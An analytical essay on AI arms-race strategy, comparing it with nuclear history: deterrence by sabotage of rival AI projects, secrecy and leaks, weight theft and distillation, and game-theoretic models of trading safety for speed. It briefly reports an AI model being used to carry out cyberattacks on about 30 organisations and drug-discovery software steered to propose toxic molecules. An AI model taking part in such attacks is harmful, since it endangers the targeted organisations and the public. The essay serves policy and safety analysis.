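A simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith provides a useful test of caution. A developer has a safety range, meaning the most capable AI it could build or release safely, and a capability frontier, meaning the most capable AI it has built or released so far. It is in danger when its frontier passes its safety range. Evaluations can show that this is about to happen, but they help only if the developer can stop. A company that has resolved never to fall behind cannot stop, however good its tests are. So a developer that claims to lead for the sake of safety should be able to say how many months of its lead it would give up, and what test result would make it do so.

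A company racing to build powerful AI can reasonably argue that researchers may need powerful models to learn how to control them, and that the models can do some of the research themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have each generation of models for half as long before a stronger one replaces it. A developer could make up for this by giving safety research more staff and computing power, but a race encourages it to spend those resources on capabilities.

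A new frontier model speeds up competitors by showing them what is possible and giving them outputs to train their own models on. Commercial success also attracts investment to the whole industry. The developers' argument holds only if the good done by one company's caution outweighs the harm it does by speeding up others, and nobody has measured either.

### When the case for racing makes racing dangerous

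Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. They then ask what else would follow.

A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have a strong motive to attack a US superintelligence project before it was finished. On this view, there are only three ways to avoid that danger. The rival might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would not need to race against it. The United States might hide its progress, but that would be hard with a project of that size. Or the rival might expect to win, in which case the race would be so close that neither side had time to spare for safety.

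The same premises increase the danger of losing control. An AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would be the worst kind to lose control of, and the sudden growth needed for a decisive lead would leave people the least time to learn how to control it. Even a successful project might harm the democracy it was meant to protect, because the few people controlling the AI would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens that the country had over its enemies.

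Katzke and Futerman conclude that the situation is a "trust dilemma", another name for the Stag Hunt, in which enough mutual confidence would prevent a race. This reasoning is persuasive against anyone who believes in a decisive advantage. It is less persuasive against a government that only wants better AI than its rivals, because a smaller prize gives those rivals less reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman recognise this and say that most American policy aims at a general technological lead and does not require a race to superintelligence.

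A government could accept all these dangers and still race. In one example, the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about survival would then build it. Restraint would be safer only if something, such as an agreement that each side can check, brought the 20 per cent risk below 10 per cent.

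Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion by changing the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma. They first lower the payoff when both countries race, to reflect the risk of catastrophe, and then lower the payoff for racing alone, because it may not bring domination.

| Result for us | As supporters of racing see it | After counting the dangers | After doubting the decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
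| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only we race | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only they race | 0 | 0 | 0 |

They warn readers not to rely much on the numbers beyond their ranking. Even the ranking in the last column does not favour restraint by itself. If the rival holds back, racing and holding back are equally good, and if the rival races, racing is better. A country that could not influence its rival would therefore lose nothing by racing.

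The argument therefore rests on Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's further claim that racing makes the rival more likely to race. If our racing made the rival certain to race, we would get 1. We would do better by holding back only if that brought the chance of the rival racing below two-thirds. They think restraint would have a substantial effect, partly because they see little sign that China is racing yet. They decline to say what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race whatever happens.

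They also rank a rival's victory as worse than a race between the two. They admit that human extinction might be much worse than domination by a rival, and Arthur Compton thought it was during the Second World War. He feared German atomic bombs as much as anyone, but when he later recalled the worry that an atomic explosion might ignite the air, he said it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. Hendrycks and colleagues report that he set the acceptable risk at three in a million, and they fear that officials in an AI race would accept more than ten per cent.

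On safety, Aschenbrenner argued that a "healthy lead" would let the United States slow down at the critical moment and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan works only if China does not attack before the United States finishes, China accepts American terms afterwards, and Washington cares about safety once it has won. The Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for controlling atomic energy, is a discouraging precedent. According to one study in Hatz's review, the Soviet Union rejected it because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

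### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues oppose a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, but they also think a voluntary halt would fail, because armed forces want the very capabilities that would trigger it. They propose that a country threatened with second place should be ready to sabotage the leader. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers hold back because each could destroy the other even after absorbing an attack. A government could respond to a dangerous project in increasingly violent ways:

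1. Spy on the developer's messages, devices and buildings.
2. Secretly corrupt the training or make the chips fail more often.
3. Openly attack data centres or their power plants by computer.
4. Attack them physically.
5. Widen the conflict, for example by threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They think this standoff largely exists already, because data centres are so hard to protect. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as usual and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in. To keep the standoff stable, they want governments to make clear in advance which actions would provoke which response, put large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary AI service.

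If sabotage worked, coming second in AI would be tolerable for the reason York gave about the hydrogen bomb, that the follower would already have a way to protect itself. But fission bombs deterred the Soviet Union from using a weapon, while sabotage has to stop a rival from developing one. A government would have to attack before the rival had harmed anybody, relying on an estimate of the rival's progress. The CIA's best estimate of the date of the first Soviet atomic bomb was wrong by nearly four years.

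Rendall and colleagues doubt that governments would attack a rival's AI projects. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late, cyberattacks may not be enough, and a country seems unlikely to bomb a nuclear power's data centres over work that looks harmless. They allow that a government might take the risk if it could see a rival's AI improving explosively, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. But by then it might have very little time to act. The precedents that Hendrycks and colleagues mention also give reason for doubt. In the early 1960s, the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme and decided against it, even though China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

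Secrecy makes sabotage easier but weakens it as a deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs often go wrong unpredictably, which gives saboteurs cover. But a developer that blames its own software for a failed run will try again, without learning that its rival can stop it. Repeated secret sabotage could still slow the project down.

The delay from sabotage would probably be temporary. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers train dangerous models without giant data centres, which leaves saboteurs fewer obvious targets. Hendrycks and colleagues, who do not claim that the standoff would last for decades, expect it to encourage governments to accept inspections, since a country that lets its rival inspect a harmless data centre is less likely to lose it to sabotage.

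The threat could instead drive developers to hide their projects or spread them over many sites. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want rivals to agree not to fortify their data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences. Each country would have to reveal enough about its AI projects to reassure the other, but not enough to help it catch up.

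## Secrecy, leaks and the effect of one's own research on the rival

A country can't judge how much it can safely reveal until it knows how its research reaches its rival. Besides signalling intent, proving that a capability is possible and leaking the method, research trains people who may take their skills elsewhere. All of these add to the spur effect and reduce the lead that the research was supposed to bring:

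gain in lead = how much sooner we have the capability − how much sooner the rival has it

If a programme saves us twelve months and the rival nine, our lead grows by three months, but both countries face the danger earlier. If it saves the rival fifteen, we end up with a shorter lead than if we had not run it.

### What secrecy can hide

Secrecy protects methods better than it hides intent. An editor can hold back a paper and a laboratory can lock up its drawings, although a spy may still copy them. But outsiders can notice the secrecy itself and work out the reason for it. During the Second World War, Soviet scientists saw that the names of leading American physicists and chemists had vanished from the journals, and realised that the United States must be working on a bomb. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, is unsure whether the Americans could realistically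 have avoided this.

Once something has been publicly demonstrated, secrecy can no longer conceal that it is possible. Before 1945, a government that funded an atomic bomb project risked losing all the money, since nobody knew whether the work would take years or decades. The bombing of Hiroshima removed that doubt for everyone, and the Soviet Union immediately expanded its programme.

Secrecy can't stop people from leaving with what they know. General Groves expected many of his scientists to go home after the war and talk, so he commissioned a public account of the project, the Smyth Report, which came out three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. Scientists could discuss what was in it, and he could prosecute them for revealing the key secrets it left out. But the first version included a sentence about a reactor problem that Groves had meant to keep secret. The second omitted that sentence,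 and Soviet readers who compared the two versions line by line learned that the problem was important.

AI companies have even less control over their former staff. Many are based in California, where courts won't enforce a contract that bars employees from joining a competitor. In 2025 Meta hired Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, and made him chief scientist of its new superintelligence laboratory.

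### Szilard's campaign

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission. When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, he asked Enrico Fermi to keep such work secret. According to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and preparing for it.

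On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris, that he might later send a cable proposing secrecy. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later about his own fission research and didn't mention secrecy, so the French had good reason to expect him to publish. No cable came for weeks. In March the French reported that fission releases neutrons, which a chain reaction needs. The physicists at Columbia University had found the same thing, and Szilard and Edward Teller persuaded a reluctant Fermi to have their papers held back.

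Szilard's group finally cabled a plan to Paris on 31 March. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, so that the date of receipt would show who was first, but the editors would delay printing. Meanwhile, laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two leading British physicists promised support. The editor of the *Physical Review* agreed to take part, and so did Niels Bohr, despite his doubts.

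Joliot refused. He disliked secrecy in principle and could hardly believe that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as he knew, only two refugees were promoting. His team might also lose funding for its work on nuclear power if another group published first. An American press release had wrongly suggested that the important facts were already out. Szilard told his colleagues that Joliot would have to give in eventually, because they could read his results but he couldn't read theirs. The Columbia group nevertheless gave up on secrecy and published.

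On 22 April the French published an estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. George Thomson decided to warn the British government, and physicists in Germany wrote to the education ministry and the War Office. The paper thus helped start nuclear programmes in countries that would soon be at war.

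Szilard's second attempt at secrecy went better. In 1940 he withheld his own paper on reactors and persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay one that pointed toward plutonium. That June Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, asked journal editors to send fission papers to his committee before publishing them. The committee circulated sensitive papers privately and promised to publish them later with their original dates. Within weeks, it had imposed complete censorship on American fission research without government help. It helped that Breit had a position in the National Academy of Sciences, which Szilard lacked, and that Germany was overrunning France. Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

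Some of the withheld ideas were easy to rediscover. Ord reports that German scientists worked out the potential of plutonium by July 1940, about two months after Turner consulted Szilard. Publication did not always help a rival. American physicists published their discovery of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium, in June 1940. Soviet scientists overlooked the paper for three years, until their spies' reports on plutonium gave them a reason to look for it.

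### The graphite measurements

In 1940, Szilard fought hardest to suppress a result about graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and the main candidates were graphite and heavy water. That spring, Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that the carbon in graphite absorbed very few neutrons. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but he eventually agreed when George Pegram, a senior colleague, asked the same.

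In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured about two and a half times as much neutron absorption in graphite as Fermi had, and concluded that graphite was unsuitable for a reactor. Germany relied on heavy water instead and never got enough. Weart therefore thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, challenge this account. They recalculated the wartime results and found that Fermi and Bothe had both used the same wrong value for how carbon scatters neutrons. Fermi's figure was close to the truth mostly by luck. Bothe overestimated the absorption by about a fifth, but his graphite did contain two to five times as much neutron-absorbing impurity as the grades Fermi's team tested.

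The Germans also knew more than the usual story suggests. In 1939, Werner Heisenberg had predicted nearly the same figure as Fermi's. Another physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found boron in Bothe's graphite a few months after the experiment. By February 1942 the German army knew about the contamination, but it concluded that purer carbon was practically impossible to make. The Americans got theirs from an unusually clean petroleum coke in Pennsylvania, and their government then took over a large manufacturer's production. Germany had lost its imports of American petroleum coke in January 1940 and was short of every other kind.

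Fermi's figure might have encouraged German physicists to search harder for clean carbon while they still had time. But Park and colleagues make a strong case that the figure alone would not have given Germany a reactor, because Germany would still have lacked the coke it needed.

Katja Grace's study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, examined Szilard's efforts. As summarised in MIRI's *New report* (2015), she judged that they probably slowed the German project, but that this may have made little difference because Germany was far behind for other reasons. Ord thinks that withholding the graphite result probably forced Germany to depend on heavy water, though he notes that Soviet scientists published accurate measurements, which the Germans apparently never noticed.

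He is more pessimistic than Grace about secrecy in general, mainly because he also considers Soviet espionage. Szilard only had to keep results from German readers of American journals, and Germany seems to have achieved little by spying. Groves, however, had to keep results from the Soviet Union, which had agents inside his laboratories.

### What the Soviet Union learned from Fuchs and Mike

Soviet spies learned a great deal about the atomic bomb. John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD Committee's report in September 1941. Klaus Fuchs supplied a very detailed account of the plutonium bomb in October 1945. By one Soviet estimate, the spies' documents came to 10,000 typewritten pages. Ord notes that historians often credit these documents with saving the Soviet Union one to two years on its bomb.

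It is less clear what the Soviets learned from spies about the hydrogen bomb. *Spy's Role in Soviet H-Bomb Now Discounted* (New York Times, 1990) reported that experts had concluded Fuchs gave away almost nothing useful, because much of the American work he passed on was seriously flawed. Goncharov gives espionage a larger role in the early Soviet theory of how to ignite fusion fuel, but says that Soviet physicists came up with many important ideas independently.

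Fuchs's reports probably mattered most as a signal of American intent. Much of the physics in the material he handed over in March 1948 was wrong, but the material led the Soviet government to bring in Tamm and Sakharov's group that June, and the group later worked out the correct physics.

The Ivy Mike test of 1952 could have helped the Soviet Union in a different way, through clues to the new design in its fallout. York suspected this in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, as did the experts quoted in 1990. Soviet participants disagreed. Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that he and a colleague collected fresh snow after the test, hoping to find traces of it, but a chemist accidentally poured the concentrated sample down the drain. The Russian translation of Hirsch and Mathews's article on the subject prompted a reply in Khariton, Adamskii and Smirnov (1996), *On the making of the Soviet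 hydrogen (thermonuclear) bomb*. Yulii Khariton, the chief designer at the Soviet weapons laboratory, denied that his country had got anything useful from Mike's fallout.

These men had reason to play down any debt to the Americans, but two pieces of evidence support their account. First, on 2 December 1952 Lavrenty Beria, who oversaw the project, wrote that the Americans had apparently tested something related to the device his own scientists were already building. He was wrong, because his scientists were building a less powerful design, which the Soviet Union tested in August 1953. Second, Soviet physicists found the better principle only in early 1954, more than a year after Mike. The American tests that spring may have encouraged them, but a successful analysis of Mike's fallout should have pointed them toward that principle much sooner.

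This weakens York's case that American restraint would have delayed the Soviet bomb. If Soviet scientists learned nothing from the fallout of the Mike test and misread the test itself, its absence would have delayed them less than he thought. That makes his worst plausible case more likely, though he thought the United States would have been safe even then.

### A warning about toxic molecules

Scientists who discover a danger may want to publish a warning, but the warning also proves that the danger is real. Virologists argued over whether to publish research on altered flu viruses a decade before a small American company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, faced the same choice. A Swiss government laboratory had asked the company to consider how its drug-discovery software could be misused. The software normally proposes new molecules and marks down those it predicts will be toxic. The company's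 researchers made it favour the toxic ones instead.

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which drug-discovery software took less than six hours to propose 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold. Some were known nerve agents, and others were new molecules that the software predicted would be even more toxic. The researchers did not make any of the molecules or work out how to, and they did not publish the list.

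Fabio Urbina's team published because they wanted colleagues to take the danger seriously. Urbina told The Verge that if his team could do this, some hostile group had probably thought of it already or soon would. The argument is reasonable when an idea is obvious to experts, as this one was, but it gets weaker the more surprising the discovery is.

In a commentary for *Science*, the chemist Derek Lowe doubted that the result changed much, since anyone who wanted to cause mass death could more easily make an existing nerve agent. Making and handling such a substance is also much harder than getting a computer to suggest one. But Lowe's argument doesn't remove the risk that new molecules might escape the lists governments use to control dangerous chemicals. Other readers could object that the paper gave the idea to people who had never considered it. The researchers limited that harm by withholding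 the molecules, but this also made it harder for outsiders to check the predictions.

### Stolen weights, copied answers and published findings

In AI, the worst leak is the theft of a model's weights, because the thief gets the finished capability and can use it without understanding how the developer made it. One defence is to limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights:

time to copy the weights = size of the file ÷ speed at which data can leave

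Copying out a two-terabyte file would take a little over two days at ten megabytes a second, but about 230 days at a hundredth of that speed, which gives the company far longer to notice. Anthropic introduced limits on the rate of outgoing data in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, as *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* explains. Anthropic did not claim that its security would stop the most capable governments, the attackers that matter most in a race between countries.

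Employees can also steal methods. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about the chips and software that Google uses to train AI, while secretly working with companies in China.

A rival can learn from a model without stealing anything from inside the company that built it. In distillation, the rival sends the model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. DeepSeek showed how well this works in January 2025, when it improved several smaller models by training them on about 800,000 examples, most produced with its own model R1.

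In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude's capabilities. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of under 700 per account, which is few enough to pass for an ordinary customer. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports tighter controls on selling chips to China, so it has an interest in stressing how much they copied. Its figures show that they tried hard to learn from Claude, but don't measure how much their models improved as a result.

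A developer can make distillation harder by checking its customers or hiding part of the output. OpenAI hid the detailed reasoning of its o1 model in September 2024, partly to protect its competitive advantage, but published evidence that the model improved when it had longer to think. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which reasoned in a similar way, and published its weights and a description of its training. Other companies were already working on this approach, so o1 may not have prompted DeepSeek's work, but it showed that the approach was worth the money.

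Developers also have to decide how much to reveal about what their models can do. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese government had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with the model doing most of the work. Security researchers complained that the company had left out technical details that would help other organisations recognise the same attackers. Publishing the report therefore revealed that such attacks were possible without giving defenders much they could use.

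Anthropic handled its next such finding more carefully. In April 2026 it announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find serious flaws in widely used software, and gave a limited group of organisations access so they could repair their systems. For many unfixed flaws, it published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. The code doesn't reveal the document, but once the company releases the document, anyone can use the code to check that it hasn't changed. Szilard's plan for journals to receive papers but not print them served a similar purpose.

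Ord expects spying to remain effective. He estimates that even a company as secure as Los Alamos would lose its key ideas between two months and two years after each breakthrough. He argues that developers can't put off safety research until just before they reach very powerful AI and count on their lead to give them time, because leaks may already have erased much of that lead.

### What secrecy costs

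Secrecy often keeps information from the people who need it most. In 1941 Lyman Briggs, who led the American uranium committee, filed away the MAUD report without showing it to his scientists. Cairncross got a summary to Moscow at about the same time as those scientists finally saw the findings, perhaps slightly earlier. The German army distributed its uranium reports only to those it thought needed them, and Bothe, whose graphite contained boron, apparently never learned directly that Hanle had found it.

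Secrecy also prevents outsiders from catching mistakes. Nobody outside the Manhattan Project could check the calculation that an atomic explosion would not ignite the air, although everyone on Earth would have died if it had been wrong. Hatz reports a similar argument by Zaidi and Dafoe, who warn that secrecy in AI policy could damage an organisation's own deliberations and the trust needed for cooperation. The closed debate over the hydrogen bomb in 1949 damaged both deliberation and trust.

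The US government took a similar risk in 2026. An executive order that June called for a voluntary arrangement under which officials could examine leading AI models for up to 30 days before release. Under its terms, no licence was required. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that in early November the government was still refusing to disclose how the arrangement worked.

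Officials have good reason to hide test questions and any dangerous answers, because publishing them could help an attacker. They have much less reason to hide which models they examine, what result would delay a release, and who decides. Without those facts, Congress and outside experts can't judge whether the tests are any good. A Chinese analyst also can't tell whether Washington wants early access to make models safer or to put their capabilities to military use first, and a cautious analyst would assume military use.

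A rival that discovers a secret policy may take it as proof of hostility. The United States and Britain were secretly buying up uranium while the Soviet Union was still their ally. A spy, probably the British diplomat Donald Maclean, had told Moscow about the purchases by early 1945, and Soviet leaders learned that their allies were already working against them.

In 1944 Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, hoping to prevent an arms race. Roosevelt was interested, but Churchill refused. Ord thinks the plan would have given away little, since Soviet spies had already obtained much of the secret, though he doubts anyone can know whether it would have worked. Churchill didn't know how much had leaked, so he gave up a chance to build trust in order to protect a secret the West had largely lost.

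Secrecy does the most lasting harm when countries want an agreement, because they can't verify promises about work they aren't allowed to see. A ban on large nuclear tests would have been an exception, since each side could have detected the other's explosions from far away. Countries have no similar way to detect what a data centre is training. Hatz describes research by Jeffrey Ding on American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China. Ding found that sharing the more complex technologies took a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

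Developers could make future inspections easier by recording every large training run and publishing a hash of each record at the time. Inspectors who later received the records could confirm that nobody had rewritten them, and rivals would learn nothing from the hashes in the meantime. The hashes wouldn't reveal a run that a developer had never recorded, so inspectors would still need an independent way to count the developer's chips and measure their use.

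## Weighing the choice with numbers and models

After a government has estimated its rival's progress, the harm from coming second, and how much its own research would spur the rival on, it still has to combine these estimates into a decision. Simple arithmetic can show which estimates the decision depends on and how wrong each would have to be to reverse it.

### A small model of the choice

The numbers in this example don't describe any real weapon or AI system. One country is deciding whether to research a capability that one rival might also acquire. The example assumes that the country's research always succeeds if the capability is feasible.

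| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| f | Chance that the capability is feasible | 0.5 |
| r | Chance that the rival gets a feasible capability even if we abstain | 0.4 |
| s | How much our research adds to that chance (the spur effect) | 0.1 or 0.3 |
| c | Cost of the research | 2 |
| L | Loss if only the rival has the capability | 100 |
| M | Loss if both have it | 50 |
| N | Loss if only we have it | 10 |

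N is above zero because a dangerous capability can harm its owner through accidents, theft or misuse. If nobody gets the capability, the loss is zero. The expected losses are:

abstaining = f·r·L

researching = f·[(r + s)·M + (1 − r − s)·N] + c

Abstaining costs 0.5 × 0.4 × 100 = 20. If s is 0.1, researching costs 0.5 × (0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 10) + 2 = 17, so the country should do the research. If s is 0.3, researching costs 21 and the country should abstain. The two choices break even at:

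s = [r·(L − M) − (1 − r)·N − c/f] ÷ (M − N) = (20 − 6 − 4) ÷ 40 = 0.25

The 20 is the benefit of not facing the rival's monopoly. The 6 is the harm from creating a capability that nobody would otherwise have had, and the 4 is the cost of the research, which matters more when the capability is unlikely to work. Dividing by 40 accounts for the harm from helping the rival.

Changing one or two inputs can reverse the answer:

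| Change to the example | Abstaining | Researching | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (s = 0.1) | 20 | 17 | Research |
| The rival is less likely to succeed (r = 0.2) | 10 | 13 | Abstain |
| Coming second matters less (L = 60) | 12 | 17 | Abstain |
| It is more dangerous for both to have it (M = 80) | 20 | 24.5 | Abstain |
| The capability is a long shot (f = 0.1) | 4 | 5 | Abstain |
| The spur effect is strong, but coming second is ruinous (s = 0.3, L = 200) | 40 | 21 | Research |

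In 1949 the two sides disagreed mostly about L, which was not far above M if existing atomic bombs could deter a Soviet Union armed with the Super. More physics could not have settled this. If L is 60, abstaining is still better, by 24 to 32, even when the capability is certain to work.

### What a paper study is worth

Suppose a free and always correct calculation could tell the country beforehand whether the capability was feasible, with no spur effect. If the answer was no, the country would stop and lose nothing. If it was yes, the country would go ahead, because researching would bring a loss of 32 and abstaining a loss of 40 (with s at 0.1). The expected loss would be half of 32, or 16.

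Without the study the expected loss was 17, so the study is worth at most 1, even though it would establish for certain whether the thing can work. The country would do the research anyway, so the study only saves the research cost of 2 in the half of cases where that money would have been wasted. A study is worth more when the decision is close. If the research cost 5, both choices would have an expected loss of 20, and the study would reduce it to 17.5. Real studies are less conclusive than this one. Ulam's calculations, for example, counted against one design for the Super but could not rule out others.

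The study itself might also spur the rival slightly. If news of a positive result by itself raised the rival's chance of success by more than five percentage points, the country would have done better without the study.

### Why more information can hurt

Free information can't hurt someone who decides alone, because they can always ignore it and choose as before. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2020) explains that in 1953 David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision made alone.

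In a game, players react to what the others know. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel borrow an example in which two players guess aloud, one after the other, whether a card is red or black. If they name the same colour, each gets $2. If they name different colours, the one who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither has seen the card, the second player names the colour the first did not, and each gets $3 on average. When both have seen it, both name the true colour and get $2. Both would be better off if neither had looked, but once they have, a player who names the wrong colour gets nothing.

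Information can also hurt a player when only that player receives it. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) describes two manufacturers of the same product who earn equal profits if they choose their output simultaneously. If the second can see the first's choice before making her own, she earns less. The first manufacturer knows she will see it, so he chooses a high output, and her best response is to produce less. She would earn more if he believed her promise to ignore what she saw, but the promise wouldn't be credible.

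A government that finds a weapon feasible has a similar problem. It may have promised not to build the weapon, but a successful test creates pressure to produce it, as Arneson warned. A rival that expects this pressure will trust the promise less and start work before the test.

This argument has limits. More information can't hurt the player who gets it in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, but a race for a dangerous capability isn't zero-sum because a disaster can harm both sides. Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, objected that the usual examples of information hurting a player compare two different games. He showed that when both are parts of one larger game and only one player learns more, that player can't end up worse off. This suggests the harm comes from the rival knowing that the other side has looked, which is a reason to do paper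 studies quietly, as long as the secrecy doesn't alarm the rival more than the study would.

### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which chance sets anywhere between zero and a maximum, μ. The team then chooses a safety level, q, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down:

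score = capability − q

The team with the highest score builds the AI, which succeeds with probability q and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 after a disaster, where e is the "enmity" between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high μ means skill matters more than cutting corners.

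Armstrong and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its own. Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and one leads by d. If the second team accepts defeat, it can expect (1 − e)·q, where q is the leader's safety level. If it cuts its own safety to just below q − d, it wins and can expect almost q − d. The leader therefore has to keep its safety low enough that the second team gains nothing by undercutting it:

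q = d ÷ e (or 1, if the lead is larger than e)

With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

Teams behave differently if each knows only its own capability. A strong team expects to win and can afford to be careful, so the winner is reckless only when every team is weak. If teams don't know even their own capability, they can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result, and they take fewer risks. For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

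| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information increases the danger, but they note an exception, shown in the last row. When teams are less hostile and skill matters little, teams that know each other's capabilities are safer than teams that know only their own.

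Armstrong and colleagues thought complete ignorance was close to the real situation in 2013, when organisations knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Frontier developers now know much more about what their methods can do, and they can't return to that ignorance.

### Adding luck to the race

In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the model but added luck. Two states compete, and the chance that one of them wins is:

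chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead in score))

Here m is the "decisiveness" of the race. If m is 0, each state has a 50 per cent chance of winning whatever its score. With a lead of 0.5, a state wins 62 per cent of the time if m is 1 and 99 per cent if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the model reduces to that of Armstrong and colleagues.

Both teams found that hostility makes a race more dangerous, and that states which don't know anyone's capability, even their own, take no more risk than states which know only their own. They also agree that in a hostile race where small leads decide the outcome, the danger is usually greatest when all capabilities are public, because states that discover they are nearly level cut their precautions to get ahead.

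When luck matters more, however, making capabilities public reduces the danger, because states that discover a large gap compete less, and this outweighs the danger from states that discover they are close. In the main example from Emery-Xu and colleagues, public knowledge is safer as long as m is below 6. At m = 6, a lead of about a third of the whole range of capabilities wins 95 per cent of the time, so in this example secrecy is safer only when the race is very decisive.

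In the basic version of the model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but in feasibility research both sides may run dangerous tests before either has won. When Emery-Xu and colleagues allowed for this in a hostile race, states in the model took less care, because each got only part of the benefit of its own caution.

They illustrate the model with four cases from history:

| | Small gap between the rivals | Large gap |
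|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities secret** | South Africa's nuclear weapons: low risk | The missile race of the 1950s: high risk |
| **Capabilities public** | The space race: high risk | Most states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

In the missile race, Soviet leaders exaggerated their strength, hoping the United States would give up. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles faster. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented this race. That is plausible, but they chose the cases to illustrate the model, so the cases don't test it.

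A state that knows it is far behind may not give up. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who fell behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to how their opponent had behaved. *Safety Not Guaranteed* presents another model, in which a state that is behind waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology if it is not very capable or if the rivals are only moderately hostile. Revealing a large lead is therefore more likely to calm a weak rival than a strong and hostile one.

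### Seeing whether the rival has stopped

In both race models, each side chooses its precautions once, so nobody can slow down in response to a rival's restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and whenever the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. The firms race if the risk is low and match the pace of safety research if it is high. In between, either outcome is possible. Holding to that pace is harder when a firm can hide its progress for a while, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

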